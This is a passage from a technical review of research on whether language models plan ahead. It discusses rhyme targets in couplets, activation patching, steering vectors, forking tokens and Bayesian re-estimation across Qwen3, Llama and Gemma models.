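The advantage of the line break grew with model size. In the Gemma-3 family, it rose from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model, on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy. It was statistically indistinguishable from zero in the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8B, but clearly positive in the largest model of each family. One would conclude from the probes alone that Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B plan their rhymes at the line break.

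Activation patching gave a different result. Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear" or "grief" and "pain". Each prompt also included the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". They copied the model's internal state at one token from a run on the "fear" version into a run on the "fright" version, then counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". One continuation that did was "and hoped that someone would appear". They drew 20 samples per pair, so each figure is based on 100 continuations.

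They replaced the state at one layer at a time and also at all layers together. The table gives the share of lines that switched to the other rhyme with the state replaced at all layers.

| Model | State replaced at last word of first line | State replaced at line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
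| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, replacing everything the model had computed at the line break almost never changed the rhyme, but replacing the state at the last word usually did. Disruption alone doesn't explain the second result, because in the two models where Ma and Rui checked, substituting zeros or a state from an unrelated sentence almost never produced the other rhyme. Jacopin similarly found that replacing the whole line-break state in the much smaller Gemma 2 2B changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

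*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which an early position can help a later one. In "pre-caching", the model computes something early because it will be useful later. With "breadcrumbs", the later position uses something that the model computed early for its next prediction anyway. Neither quite fits the rhyme information at the line break in Qwen3-32B, since later positions hardly seem to use it.

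Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe another possibility, which they call circuit sharing. A model applies the same weights at every position, so if it learns to compute something where that is useful, it may compute it elsewhere too. In one of their toy tasks, a small model reads a run of random tokens and must then write the one that appeared most often. Keeping a tally doesn't help it predict the random tokens, yet a probe could recover the tally while the model was still reading them. The tally was much harder to recover when the researchers blocked both circuit sharing and pre-caching during training. A model that extracts rhyme sounds near the end of a line might also extract them at the line break, without having a plan. Nobody has shown that this happens in Qwen3-32B, but it would produce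 the pattern that Ma and Rui found.

Probes can mislead in prose as well. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt could predict fairly well which of four common animals Llama-3-8B would choose. But when they replaced that token's state at every layer with the state from a prompt that led to another animal, the models switched to that animal less than 10% of the time.

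### Gemma-3-27B as the exception

In Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, patching the last word of the first line redirects the rhyme in early layers, while patching the line break does nothing. Around layer 30 this reverses. Patching the line break works best at layer 33, where it redirected 63% of lines (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). A patch can affect only later layers, and the model has probably copied the rhyme to the line break by layer 30, so changing the last word after that no longer redirects the rhyme.

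Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 do most of the copying. At the line break, three of them direct at least 95% of their attention to the last word. To isolate this route, Ma and Rui changed only the last word's state, recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break, and inserted only those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This redirected 57% of lines, 90% as many as replacing the whole state did. The same procedure with random sets of heads redirected none.

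Five pairs are weak evidence about rhymes in general, and their success rates at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90%. However, Ma and Rui repeated the comparison with steering vectors for ten rhyme families, building the vectors from 100 first lines per family. Steering at the line break, between layers 30 and 40, produced the new rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines from Gemma-3-27B but had no clear effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

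Size alone doesn't explain the exception, because Llama-3.1-70B is much larger and doesn't behave this way. Ma and Rui don't settle on a cause, and they note that the line break might influence the rhyme only when researchers insert something there.

Maar and colleagues prevented Gemma-3-27B from attending to the last word of the first line, to the line break, or to both. It rhymed poorly only when they blocked both, so even the open model with the best evidence for a stored target could rhyme without it. But its second lines led to their rhymes most reliably when both positions were available, which suggests that the stored copy helps somewhat.

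### What lookup predicts after a departure

In the earlier example, the sampler draws "someone" instead of "dawn" after "and hoped that". A model that looks up its rhyme can still end the line with one. When the line seems about to end, it reads "fright" again and writes whichever "-ight" word fits. This isn't replanning in any strict sense, because there was no earlier target to replace.

A line that still rhymes after an odd word is therefore poor evidence of a robust plan. Better evidence would be a model preferring "night" to other rhymes that fit the new line equally well, because a model that looks up only the sound should have no such preference.

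Lookup can fail when the line leaves no room for a word with the sound the cue supplies. After "and hoped that someone would be", a model has few natural ways to end on "-ight". Qwen3-14B missed the rhyme in about 40% of couplets without any departure, which may be partly due to late lookup or a poor grasp of how words sound. A departure could also interfere with the features that mark the approaching end of the line. If those features never activate, the model may never look up the cue, even though it is still in the text.

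### Does steering change a plan or a cue?

Lookup could also explain the steering results. Maar and colleagues could redirect the rhyme in all 23 of their models by adding a vector at the last word of the first line, and they took this as evidence that the models represent a planned rhyme there. But if a model looks back at that word later, the vector may only have changed the information it retrieves. Adding an "-ain" vector to the state at "brick" would then be much like editing the first line to end in "pain", and the model would rhyme with the altered cue without needing a plan.

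Several details support this objection. Steering at the last word typically worked best in the lower layers, where the state still consists largely of the word itself. Ma and Rui's published successes include patches at layers 0 and 1, which come close to swapping one word for another. If the vector were changing a plan that models form before starting the second line, one might expect steering at the line break to work too, but it had a strong effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

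The usual reply is that steering also changes the words before the rhyme. A model that used the cue only to choose the last word would have written the rest of the line as before. Hanna and Ameisen measured how many tokens a steered line shares with the original before the two diverge. In the 8B and 14B models, steered lines diverged earlier than lines randomly resampled without steering. In the 0.6B and 1.7B models, they diverged no earlier. Maar and colleagues also found changes in the middle of the line.

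This reply rules out a lookup that happens only at the last word, but not earlier or repeated lookups. In Qwen3-14B the near-end features switch on about halfway through the line, and in Gemma-2-9B the two heads that carry the rhyme attend to the end of the first line throughout the second. An altered cue could change the words at any of those points, even if the model hadn't chosen an ending before it started the line. A change in the middle of the line also doesn't show that the new words prepare for the new rhyme, and Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that they did in Qwen3.

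The disagreement is partly about definitions. Maar and colleagues use a broader definition of forward planning, which includes the sound of "brick" even if the model only uses it later. But whether the model looks up this cue later or stores a target at the line break matters when its text departs from the plan. To test which it does, one could let a model write half of the second line, then change the stored state at "brick" without changing the line break or the words already written. A model that looks up the cue should switch to the new rhyme, while a model that reads a target stored at the line break should keep the old one.

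### Planning and improvising in the same model

A single model may both plan and improvise. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, developed a procedure for classifying individual predictions as one or the other. To count as planning, a feature must promote a word that the model will write later. Suppressing the feature must also change the next token and at least one token on the way to that word, and prevent the word from appearing. If suppression prevents the word only when applied immediately before it, they call the prediction improvisation.

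Given the carrot couplet on which Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned "rabbit", Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met the conditions for planning. Features for sounds such as "et" and for compulsion, as in "had to grab", combined to produce "habit" only at the last word. This is close to the improvisation the researchers in the Haiku study had expected to find.

The same model did seem to plan when it wrote code. Nainani and colleagues tested 60 short Python exercises that the instruction-trained version of Gemma-2-2B could solve. They could classify 24, finding planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. One task was to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which Python numbers as 1. When the model was about to write the comma after the list's name, a feature for "1" was already active. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead, leaving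 out the instruction to sort by the second item.

These classifications need some caution. The researchers excluded cases where the later word already appeared in the prompt, because the model might just be attending to it, and cases where suppression produced nonsense. Some remaining examples are surprising. In an exercise whose solution contains the factor (n+2), the earliest feature they count as planning the "2" is active in the model's first layer at the word "find" in the task description. The model can hardly have worked out the formula by then, so the feature may reflect a general association that happens to help.

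The comparison with the base version of Gemma-2-2B is more persuasive. The base model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In the (n+2) exercise, it had features for the correct "2" but also for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the model produced the right formula, so the correct target was already there.

Nainani and colleagues also found that the model switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next, with no clear pattern. The effect of a departure may therefore depend on where it occurs. An unexpected token could disrupt an expression the model had planned but make no difference to the next, which it would have improvised anyway.

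## The view that the target is re-estimated as text accumulates

On the third view, a model has a spread of probability over the ways its text could continue, rather than a single target. Some of these continuations end in "rabbit", some in "habit" and a few in other words. Each new token makes some continuations more likely and others less. The target is the most probable ending at that moment, so it can change without a special replanning process.

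This is compatible with the fixed cache, because the model can reach a different estimate at each new position.

### Weighing endings against the words so far

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, express this view with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence:

P(s | I, φ) ∝ P(I | s, φ) · P(s | φ).

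Here s is a whole planned sequence, I is the context and φ is the kind of task. A plan's weight is proportional to its prior (how probable it was before considering the context) times its likelihood (how well it explains the context). Each word the model writes becomes part of the context, so the weights change at every step.

The carrot couplet can illustrate this with invented numbers. Before the second line, "rabbit" has a weight of 0.6, "habit" 0.3 and all other endings combined 0.1. After "His hunger", the sampler produces "was a powerful". Those words have a probability of 0.02 in lines that end in "rabbit", 0.2 in lines that end in "habit" and 0.05 in lines with other endings.

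| Ending | Weight before | Likelihood of "was a powerful" | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rabbit" | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.16 |
| "habit" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.060 | 0.78 |
| other | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.06 |

The products add up to 0.077, and dividing each by that total gives the new weights. "Habit" was half as likely as "rabbit" and is now five times as likely. One unlikely phrase has changed the target through the same update the model makes after every phrase.

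The calculation depends on how much better the words fit one ending than another. Even a very strange phrase would leave the weights unchanged if it fit all the endings equally badly. In the earlier example, "someone" in place of "dawn" suits "night" and "light" about equally, so it should hardly affect the balance between them. The old target also keeps some weight ("rabbit" still has 0.16), and later words could make it the target again.

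Part of this view is true of every language model. A model assigns a probability to every possible text, so one can always calculate the probability of each ending given the words so far. These probabilities obey Bayes' rule even if the model improvises every rhyme. The view is substantial only if it includes the claim that the model represents these probabilities internally and uses them to choose its words. Observing that the endings shift as text accumulates cannot establish this claim.

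Experiments in toy settings give some reason to expect such a representation. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied transformers (the type of network behind current language models) trained on data from processes with hidden states. From the residual stream, they could recover the probabilities that an ideal observer would give to each hidden state. Those probabilities carry information about the whole future of the sequence, although the transformers were trained only to predict the next token. In a similar setting, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that the final layer matched the ideal observer but the intermediate representation had a markedly different structure. Neither result shows that a large model tracks the possible endings of a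 line of verse in this way.

### Height guesses and random numbers

Yan and colleagues propose an explanation for why plans read from a model's early states often fail to predict its later words. They suggest that human-written text is slightly unfamiliar to a model, so many responses seem plausible and the prior dominates. The model's own output is more familiar, so as it accumulates, the likelihood sharpens, and the plan shifts away from the prior and then settles. If so, later output should become easier to predict from internal states as a response goes on, and any early bias should fade.

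In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct guessed the heights of people picked at random from the UK population. Each model wrote 69 sequences of 60 heights under greedy decoding, starting from a different height each time. The researchers used linear regression to predict later guesses from earlier internal states. The share of variance explained, R², fell steeply with the distance between the state and the guess, so the states were informative mainly about the next few guesses. At a fixed distance of eight tokens, which reaches the third guess ahead, R² rose over the sequence, reaching nearly 0.8 in Llama and approaching 1 in Qwen.

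Yan and colleagues take this as a plan settling down, but there is a simpler explanation. Greedy output often becomes repetitive. If a model ends up cycling through the same few heights, its state at one comma will predict the third guess ahead almost perfectly, because the state reflects where the model is in the cycle. They don't report checking for this. Nor do they report testing the regressions on held-out sequences, which matters because each regression had 69 data points and several thousand numbers per state to fit them with. (They used LASSO, a method that reduces overfitting by setting many coefficients to zero, but it doesn't eliminate the problem.)

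The results are also only correlations, since the researchers never altered a state to see whether the later guesses changed. They also used greedy decoding, which rules out the chance departures from the plan that the view is supposed to explain.

The second experiment has a known correct answer. The researchers gave each model 64 integers drawn from a normal distribution, without describing the distribution, and asked for 64 more. They then showed the model only its own 64 numbers and asked for another 64. They repeated this 100 times for each of seven means. The table gives the average first number of each continuation.

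| True mean | Llama, after real samples | Llama, after its own output | Qwen, after real samples | Qwen, after its own output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.70 | 49.24 | 49.23 | 50.50 |
| 30 | 29.41 | 33.68 | 27.10 | 28.98 |
| 10 | −1.91 | 9.39 | 8.51 | 10.21 |
| 0 | −9.63 | −2.71 | −4.35 | −3.24 |
| −10 | −14.53 | −14.28 | −14.26 | −13.04 |
| −30 | −31.84 | −34.29 | −29.52 | −29.12 |
| −50 | −47.67 | −49.84 | −50.86 | −50.37 |

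After real samples, the models often started too low and then drifted back toward the true mean, sometimes overshooting it. When Llama continued from its own output instead, its first number was much closer to the true mean for means of 50, 10 and 0, but further away for 30 and −30. For Qwen, none of the seven differences between the two conditions was statistically significant.

The errors don't quite match what a prior would produce. Yan and colleagues describe the early bias as a pull toward about −30. In the simplest Bayesian model, that pull should be stronger the further the true mean is from −30. Yet Llama's first number was about 12 too low when the mean was 10, less than 1 too low when it was 30, and about 6 too low when it was 50. The experiment measured only the models' output, and Yan and colleagues leave open whether free text behaves like lists of numbers.

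A related account has much stronger quantitative support. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that text supplies evidence and steering changes the prior. With logarithms, the two simply add:

log(odds after the text) = log(prior odds) + log(likelihood ratio).

They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of questions answered in the style of a persona, steered it at various strengths, and measured how often it answered the next question in the same style. Their formula, which also gives each extra example slightly less weight, predicted the results at steering strengths they hadn't used to fit it, with an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas.

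Because the logarithms add, the probability follows an S-shaped curve. One more example changes the probability little at either end of the curve and a lot in the middle, so small changes can produce sudden shifts in behaviour. If rhyme targets worked like this, an odd word could easily overturn a target that was only slightly ahead but would rarely overturn one that was far ahead. In the carrot example, steering would have to multiply the prior odds of "rabbit" over "habit" by more than five to undo the effect of "was a powerful". But a persona built up over dozens of examples is very different from a rhyme eight words ahead, and none of the verse experiments described so far tested whether the effects of steering and text add in this way.

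### Single draws that change the outcome

In their work on forking tokens in GPT-3.5, Bigelow and colleagues measured how far one draw can move the outcome. They considered every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations from each, and recorded the final answers. They then calculated the outcome distribution at each position t:

o(t) = Σ p(w) · o(t, w),

where the sum runs over the possible tokens w, p(w) is the probability of drawing w at that position, and o(t, w) is the spread of final answers that follow it. A fork is a place where this distribution changes abruptly.

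They analysed 30 questions in each of seven tasks, at a cost of about a million tokens per answer. The share of answers with at least one abrupt change varied widely:

- 63% when the model had to join up the last letters of four names
- 27% to 43% in four sets of maths and knowledge questions
- 7% in short stories that had to end in one of two given ways
- none in puzzles about flipping a coin

Some forks are easy to understand, such as the one where GPT-3.5 had to name the actress, but others are odd. In one maths problem whose correct answer was 21, the model's most common final answer was $3,528 if it opened a bracket after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it sampled another token there.

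Bigelow and colleagues compare this with human speech. A person who means to say that Billy woke up in a hotel, but says "hole" by mistake, is unlikely to change the story to fit. They suggest that a language model might change the story, but they didn't test the comparison. A model with a firmly represented target might behave more like the person.

They also described GPT-3.5's dynamics as more chaotic than its confident final answers suggest. A larger follow-up, *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), changes that picture. It ran 100 multiple-choice questions through two models with 8 billion parameters, taking 200 continuations per alternative and generating 1.77 billion tokens. As the number of continuations, S, increased, the fluctuations from token to token shrank almost exactly in proportion to 1/√S, as sampling noise does. The underlying curves were flat or drifted slowly,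 with a few sharp jumps. On the Bayesian view, most tokens therefore fit the competing answers about equally well, and only a few strongly favour one. There is less evidence on large jumps. The analysis covered 35 questions for jumps that moved at least 15% of the probability and 21 for those that moved at least 20%.

A model can also be unsure of its next word without being unsure of its answer. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) distinguishes the two by interrupting a model after each line of its reasoning, asking for its final answer, and measuring how much the answer has shifted. In one solution that OLMo-3.1-32B-Think wrote to a competition maths problem, the researchers marked the ten places where the answer shifted most and the ten where the wording was least predictable. The model's actual chance of getting the problem right moved by a total of 1.56 at the places where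 the answer shifted most, and by 0.44 at those with the least predictable wording. Six of the places with unpredictable wording came after the outcome was settled. An unlikely token is therefore a poor sign that a plan has changed, as the worked example would suggest.

Sometimes a fork depends on little more than how common a word is. The experiments in *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) weakened a direction in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that represents the general frequency of words. In one problem, the unmodified model wrote "There are 4 friends", added a comma, and then left the birthday host out of the count. The modified model wrote "invited" instead of the comma and counted correctly. "Invited" had already been among the unmodified model's top three choices. This is one of three examples chosen as illustrations, but it shows that the prior that decides a fork may concern single words rather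 than endings.

### Traces of the paths not taken

If a model keeps track of several possible outcomes, its internal states should reflect them, and it should be easier to steer before one outcome dominates. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested both ideas in Llama-3.2 3B. Their main example is a problem about a book that sells at a 10% profit for 27.50, which asks for the profit or loss if it sells for 25.75. The correct answer is a 3% profit, but the model gave a 3% loss. By regenerating the text, they found that the outcomes diverged at the 114th token, the word "loss".

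They built a steering vector for "3% profit" from 500 solutions that reached this answer and 500 that didn't, then tried adding it from each token onward. Steering worked fairly well up to the fork and almost never after it. Across the tokens of this one solution, steering success correlated at 0.57 with the probability that the unsteered model would still give the correct answer. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports that internal states at the first few generated tokens predict moderately well whether steering will succeed.

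One would expect this if the model's options narrow as it writes. But the word "loss" was now in the text, and a model could be reading it there, with no separate internal record of a decision. The steering vector is also hard to interpret because it came from near the end of the solutions, where the answer was probably already written. It may represent an answer the model has given more than one it plans to give.

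Zur and colleagues also trained probes to predict the outcome distribution from Llama's internal state at each token. To find out how much any reader could infer from the text, they trained similar probes on a different model, Gemma-2 2B, as it read the same solutions. On ten maths problems, the prediction error was 0.11 with Llama's states and 0.19 with Gemma's, compared with 0.85 for always guessing the most common answer. So most of the information was available from the text, but Llama's states seemed to contain some that Gemma's did not. Gemma is the smaller model, however, so the difference may only reflect a poorer understanding of the solutions.

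Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, ran a broader test on four reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The prompts allowed two outcomes, such as refusing a request or complying with it. Depending on the model and prompt set, 23% to 88% of prompts led to both outcomes within ten attempts. The researchers cut the responses off after each sentence, sampled ten completions from each point, and trained probes to predict the share with a given outcome. The probes identified the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time. Probes trained only on finished answers did much worse on the earlier reasoning, which suggests that a model represents a likely future behaviour differently from one already in its text.

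In one example, a model complied with a request in seven of ten completions after a first sentence that began "Okay, so I need to" and in four of ten after one that began "Alright, so I need to". This difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't establish that such a small change in wording has a large effect.

A more convincing result comes from using the probes to select text. At each step, the researchers sampled several candidate sentences and kept the one for which the probes, reading the model's internal state, predicted the most or the least of the behaviour. In one model, selecting for the most raised the share of answers that favoured short-term rewards from 46% to 89%, and selecting for the least lowered it to 5%. The researchers only chose among sentences the model might have written anyway, without altering its internal state, so the sentences a model happens to sample can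 have a large influence on its answer.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for traces of alternatives a model did not choose. They trained small models to find a path between two points in a network. Each problem had two correct paths and a decoy path, and the three shared no intermediate points. They compressed the model's internal states from before its first output token into simple codes and measured how much information the codes held about each path. When the model took one correct path, its states held 7.6 times as much information about the other correct path as about the decoy. The ratio fell to 1.45 with longer paths.

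The states held information about text further ahead in some tasks than in others. In an artificial grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens. On short paths, the states held more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, which could mean that the model worked backward from the goal. These measurements show that the information was present but don't show that the model used it. A model may also need to identify both correct paths to find either one, and it could do this without assigning them weights and revising those weights as it writes.

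### Answers that form early and answers that form late

Re-estimation seems to matter more for some questions than for others. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. They trained probes to predict the final answer from the models' internal states up to a given point, and had another language model try to identify the answer from the written reasoning alone.

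On questions that mostly require recall, the probes were accurate almost from the start, well before the written reasoning revealed the answer. On graduate-level science questions, they began near chance and improved gradually. In DeepSeek-R1, they improved at about the same rate as the model that read only the text. Stopping the reasoning once a probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. So whether a model has an answer ready before it writes anything or arrives at it through the text can depend on the question.

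Language models seem to decide early whether to use an external tool. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found that simple probes could predict these decisions before any visible reasoning, and that steering at that point could influence them. Steering also usually lengthened the reasoning, as the model either resisted the change or rationalised it. This fits the early-target view, in which the words partly follow from a decision the model has already made.

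Changing the text sometimes has little effect. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) replaced the sentence in which a model proposed an answer with a more confident or more doubtful one. This had only a modest effect on whether the model backtracked or stopped reasoning, about the same as mild steering or slightly less.

In verse, the evidence for gradual re-estimation is weak. If a model refined its estimate of the rhyme word as the line grew, a probe should predict that word better from later tokens. Ma and Rui found the opposite in all three models they examined this way, with probes doing substantially better at the last word of the first line and at the line break than at any token of the second line. That doesn't rule out re-estimation, because the model could combine the stored rhyme with the newer words only when it has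 to choose an ending. But re-estimation of that kind would look much like lookup until the end of the line. When Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models middle words written for a different rhyme, the models still returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so those words can't have been strong evidence for the new one.

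## Whether the rebuilt words lead to the new target

When researchers change a model's rhyme target, the second line usually changes in the middle as well as at the end. On the early-target view, the new words should make the new ending easier to reach, as "sun and" does for "rain". But the words can also change without leading to the new ending, because once one word differs, the model is continuing a different text, and that alone may change the rest of the line. Jacopin found an extreme case in small open models, where injecting a word at the line break tended to make it the first word of the new line and left the rhyme unchanged.

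Two groups have tested whether the new words prepare for the new ending, and they disagree. Maar and colleagues conclude that the words do prepare for it in all 23 of their models. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the larger Qwen3 models can aim at a new rhyme but mostly don't choose the words before it to lead there.

### Guessing the rhyme from the second line alone

If a line leads to its rhyme, a reader who sees only that line should have a fair chance of guessing the last word. Maar and colleagues based a "regeneration" test on this idea, with the model itself as the reader:

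1. The model writes 1,000 couplets from first lines in one rhyme family.
2. The researchers delete the first line, so that nothing in the prompt calls for a rhyme.
3. They delete the last word of the second line.
4. The model, without steering, writes a new last word.
5. The researchers count how often this word belongs to the rhyme family of the deleted first line.

For example, Gemma-2-9B wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick". In the test, the model would get only "And stood for years, enduring every". Many readers would expect "storm" next, so the line doesn't lead to "trick" especially well. The steered version, "enduring sun and", almost has to end in "rain".

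Ordinary model verse also varies in how well a line leads to its rhyme word. In Hanna and Ameisen's sample couplets, Qwen3-4B follows a line about "emerald trees" with "Singing the hush of a summer breeze", where "summer" leads naturally to "breeze". Qwen3-14B follows "where vows take root" with "A love that grows in tender fruit", and few readers would guess "fruit" from "tender". Both lines rhyme, so counting rhymes would score them the same.

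Maar and colleagues also ran the test on steered lines, this time counting endings from the family they had steered toward. They used 20 pairs of families, which gave 20,000 steered couplets per model.

Some last words will fall in the right family by accident, so the researchers needed a chance level. Let r(f, g) be the share of lines written to rhyme with family f that the model, seeing only the line, completes with a word from family g. Then:

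- The unsteered score is the average of r(f, f), where the two families are the same.
- The chance level is the average of r(f, g) over all cases where they differ.

This comparison controls for some rhymes being more common than others. If words in "-ight" ended 8% of lines no matter which target the lines were written for, they would raise both averages by about the same amount.

Every model's unsteered score was above chance, and its steered score was close to its unsteered score. In Gemma-3-27B, the two scores were also close for individual rhyme families. The chance level comes from lines written for other rhymes, so steered lines lead to the new rhyme more often than ordinary lines written for a different rhyme do. The results hardly changed when the researchers kept only couplets whose first line ended in a word that every model treats as a single token.

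### What the regeneration test leaves open

A line's subject, as well as its wording, can make its rhyme word predictable. First lines that end in "night" are often about darkness, and second lines usually stay on the same subject. A second line about darkness may well end in "light" even if the model had not planned to end on that sound, which could raise the unsteered score.

This explanation is weaker for the steered score, because a line steered toward "-ain" may still follow a first line about a brick house. The steering vector could bring in a subject of its own, for instance if most of the "-ain" lines used to build it ended in "rain". Maar and colleagues replaced badly unbalanced sets of lines with new ones that used 17 different rhyme words, five times each. They did this because balanced sets produced better steering vectors, but it also makes a shared subject less likely.

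The test also doesn't show how early in the line the preparation begins. In "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", the word "golden" alone might be enough to produce "light". Deleting the last three or four words instead of one would show whether the earlier part of the line also leads toward the rhyme.

A score above chance also doesn't mean that the model needed the preparation. Because it could still read the first line, it might have found a rhyme just as easily after different words. Hanna and Ameisen's experiment is directly relevant to this possibility.

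### Exchanging the old line and the new one

Hanna and Ameisen steered with transcoder features instead of an average difference between lines, so they first had to find the features that represent rhyme sounds. They counted a feature if the ten tokens that activated it most strongly were short, were not mostly the same word, and included at least seven that began with the same vowel or ended with the same consonant. They say this rule rarely picks a wrong feature but misses a fair number of right ones.

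For each couplet, the researchers multiplied the rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3. They then set the rhyme features from a random couplet with a different sound to 7 times their original values. They chose both multipliers by trial and error. With both changes in place, the model wrote a new second line.

In the larger models (8B and 14B), about 40% of the new lines ended in the new rhyme, or up to 60% counting words that shared only the vowel. The unsteered 14B model rhymed only about 60% of the time, so steering worked moderately well. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning.

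They had two second lines for each couplet, one written normally and one written under steering. They removed the last word of each second line and gave the model both versions of the couplet, with the first line unchanged. The model supplied the missing word twice for each version, once with steering toward the new rhyme and once without. The left-hand results count endings in the new rhyme, and the right-hand results count endings in the original one.

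| Second line given to the model | With steering: ends in the new rhyme | Without steering: ends in the original rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Written normally | About as often as after the steered line | Nearly 100% |
| Written under steering | About as often as after the normal line | Nearly 60% |

The steering results are the main evidence against preparation. The model reached the new rhyme little or no more often after the steered line than after the old one, but it should have reached it more often if it had chosen the steered line's words to prepare for that rhyme. It is as if a model steered toward "-ain" could finish "enduring every" with "strain" as easily as "enduring sun and" with "rain".

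In the results without steering, by contrast, the original rhyme returned less often after the steered line than after the normal one. This could mean that the normal line led to it better, but Hanna and Ameisen point out that the normal line's rate of nearly 100% is inflated, because they used only couplets that the model had already rhymed successfully. Given its own line without the last word, the model is in almost the same position as when it first wrote the rhyme, so it will usually write the same rhyme again, even if the line did nothing to prepare for it.

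A fairer comparison would use a third line, sampled without steering for the same first line. If the original rhyme also returned about 60% of the time after such lines, the steered words would hinder it no more than other unfamiliar words do. If it returned 85% of the time, the steered words would be drawing the model away from it. The 40% or so of endings after the steered line that didn't return to the original rhyme are also ambiguous. Some may have rhymed with the new target, which would be evidence of preparation, and others may not have rhymed with anything.

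The larger models (8B and 14B) did somewhat better than the smaller ones. Their steered lines made the new rhyme slightly more likely with steering and the original rhyme less likely without steering. Hanna and Ameisen read this as a trend toward backward planning, but not as strong backward planning.

### How much and how early the line changes

It is easier to test whether steering changes the middle of the line at all. Hanna and Ameisen compared steered lines with lines resampled at a temperature of 1. The steered lines diverged sooner in the 8B and 14B models but not in the two smallest. In the larger models, they did so even under greedy decoding, so randomness can't explain the result. The rhyme features in these models therefore affect words well before the rhyme.

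This doesn't show that the new words help the model reach the new target. Multiplying a set of features by 7 disturbs the model strongly, which might change the early words for reasons that have little to do with the rhyme. Changing unrelated features by the same factors would help to separate the effect of the rhyme from the effect of a strong disturbance. Hanna and Ameisen ran a control of this kind in their tests of articles and verbs, and found that changing random features had little effect.

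Maar and colleagues measured the change in another way. They gave the model a finished couplet, with and without the steering vector, and compared its predictions at every position in the second line. They counted the positions where the most likely next token differed. They also counted the positions where the two sets of probabilities were far apart, which they defined as a Kullback–Leibler divergence above 1:

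KL = Σ p(w) · log(p(w) / q(w)),

where p(w) is the probability of token w without steering and q(w) is its probability with steering. The divergence is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as steering makes the originally likely tokens less likely.

Larger models and instruction-trained models generally showed more change by these measures. The base versions of Gemma 2 had unusually high divergences that their other scores didn't match, so the threshold of 1 may not mean the same thing in every model. The position of the first change varied much less with model size than the amount of change did. This seems to conflict with the clear size difference that Hanna and Ameisen found. However, a model's predictions can shift at a position without changing the word it writes there, so the two groups were not measuring quite the same thing.

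An early change didn't necessarily produce a better line. Across all couplets, the measures rose and fell with the model's ability to rhyme. But Maar and colleagues found that among couplets the models rhymed reliably, an earlier change was not associated with better rhyming. In some cases, the new target affected the line early, but the model wrote a suitable rhyme word too soon, before the line could naturally end.

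### Preparing for one particular word

Preparation is easier to recognise where the grammar requires it, as when a planned "accountant" leads a model to write "an". To check that this was more than a direct association between the two words, Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for planned nouns such as "accountant" while holding the model's other features fixed, which blocked any effect that ran through them. The intervention then had a much weaker effect, and amplifying the noun features made the right article less likely about as often as more likely. So the planned noun seems to influence the article largely through other features, such as those that promote "an".

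They found similar evidence in Chinese, where changing the planned noun sometimes also changed the measure word that has to come before it. A measure word goes between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread", and different nouns take different measure words. In ten sentences, they suppressed the features for one planned noun and amplified those for another. The measure word changed to match the new noun in 20% to 52% of cases, and larger models generally did better. Holding the other features fixed roughly halved the effect. Ten sentences is a small set, and some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that the noun's features might promote them directly.

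In verse, no single word has to come before "night". To look for preparation in freer text, Hanna and Ameisen used the features for particular upcoming words that they had found in a minority of couplets. For each model, they chose the ten words with the most such features. They then amplified these features to 3, 5 or 7 times their original values while the model continued fragments of 5 to 15 tokens from simple children's stories. They chose these fragments because the model was unlikely to have a strong plan of its own there.

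A successful continuation had to meet three conditions:

- It contained the target word.
- It made sense up to that word.
- The words before the target had changed to suit it.

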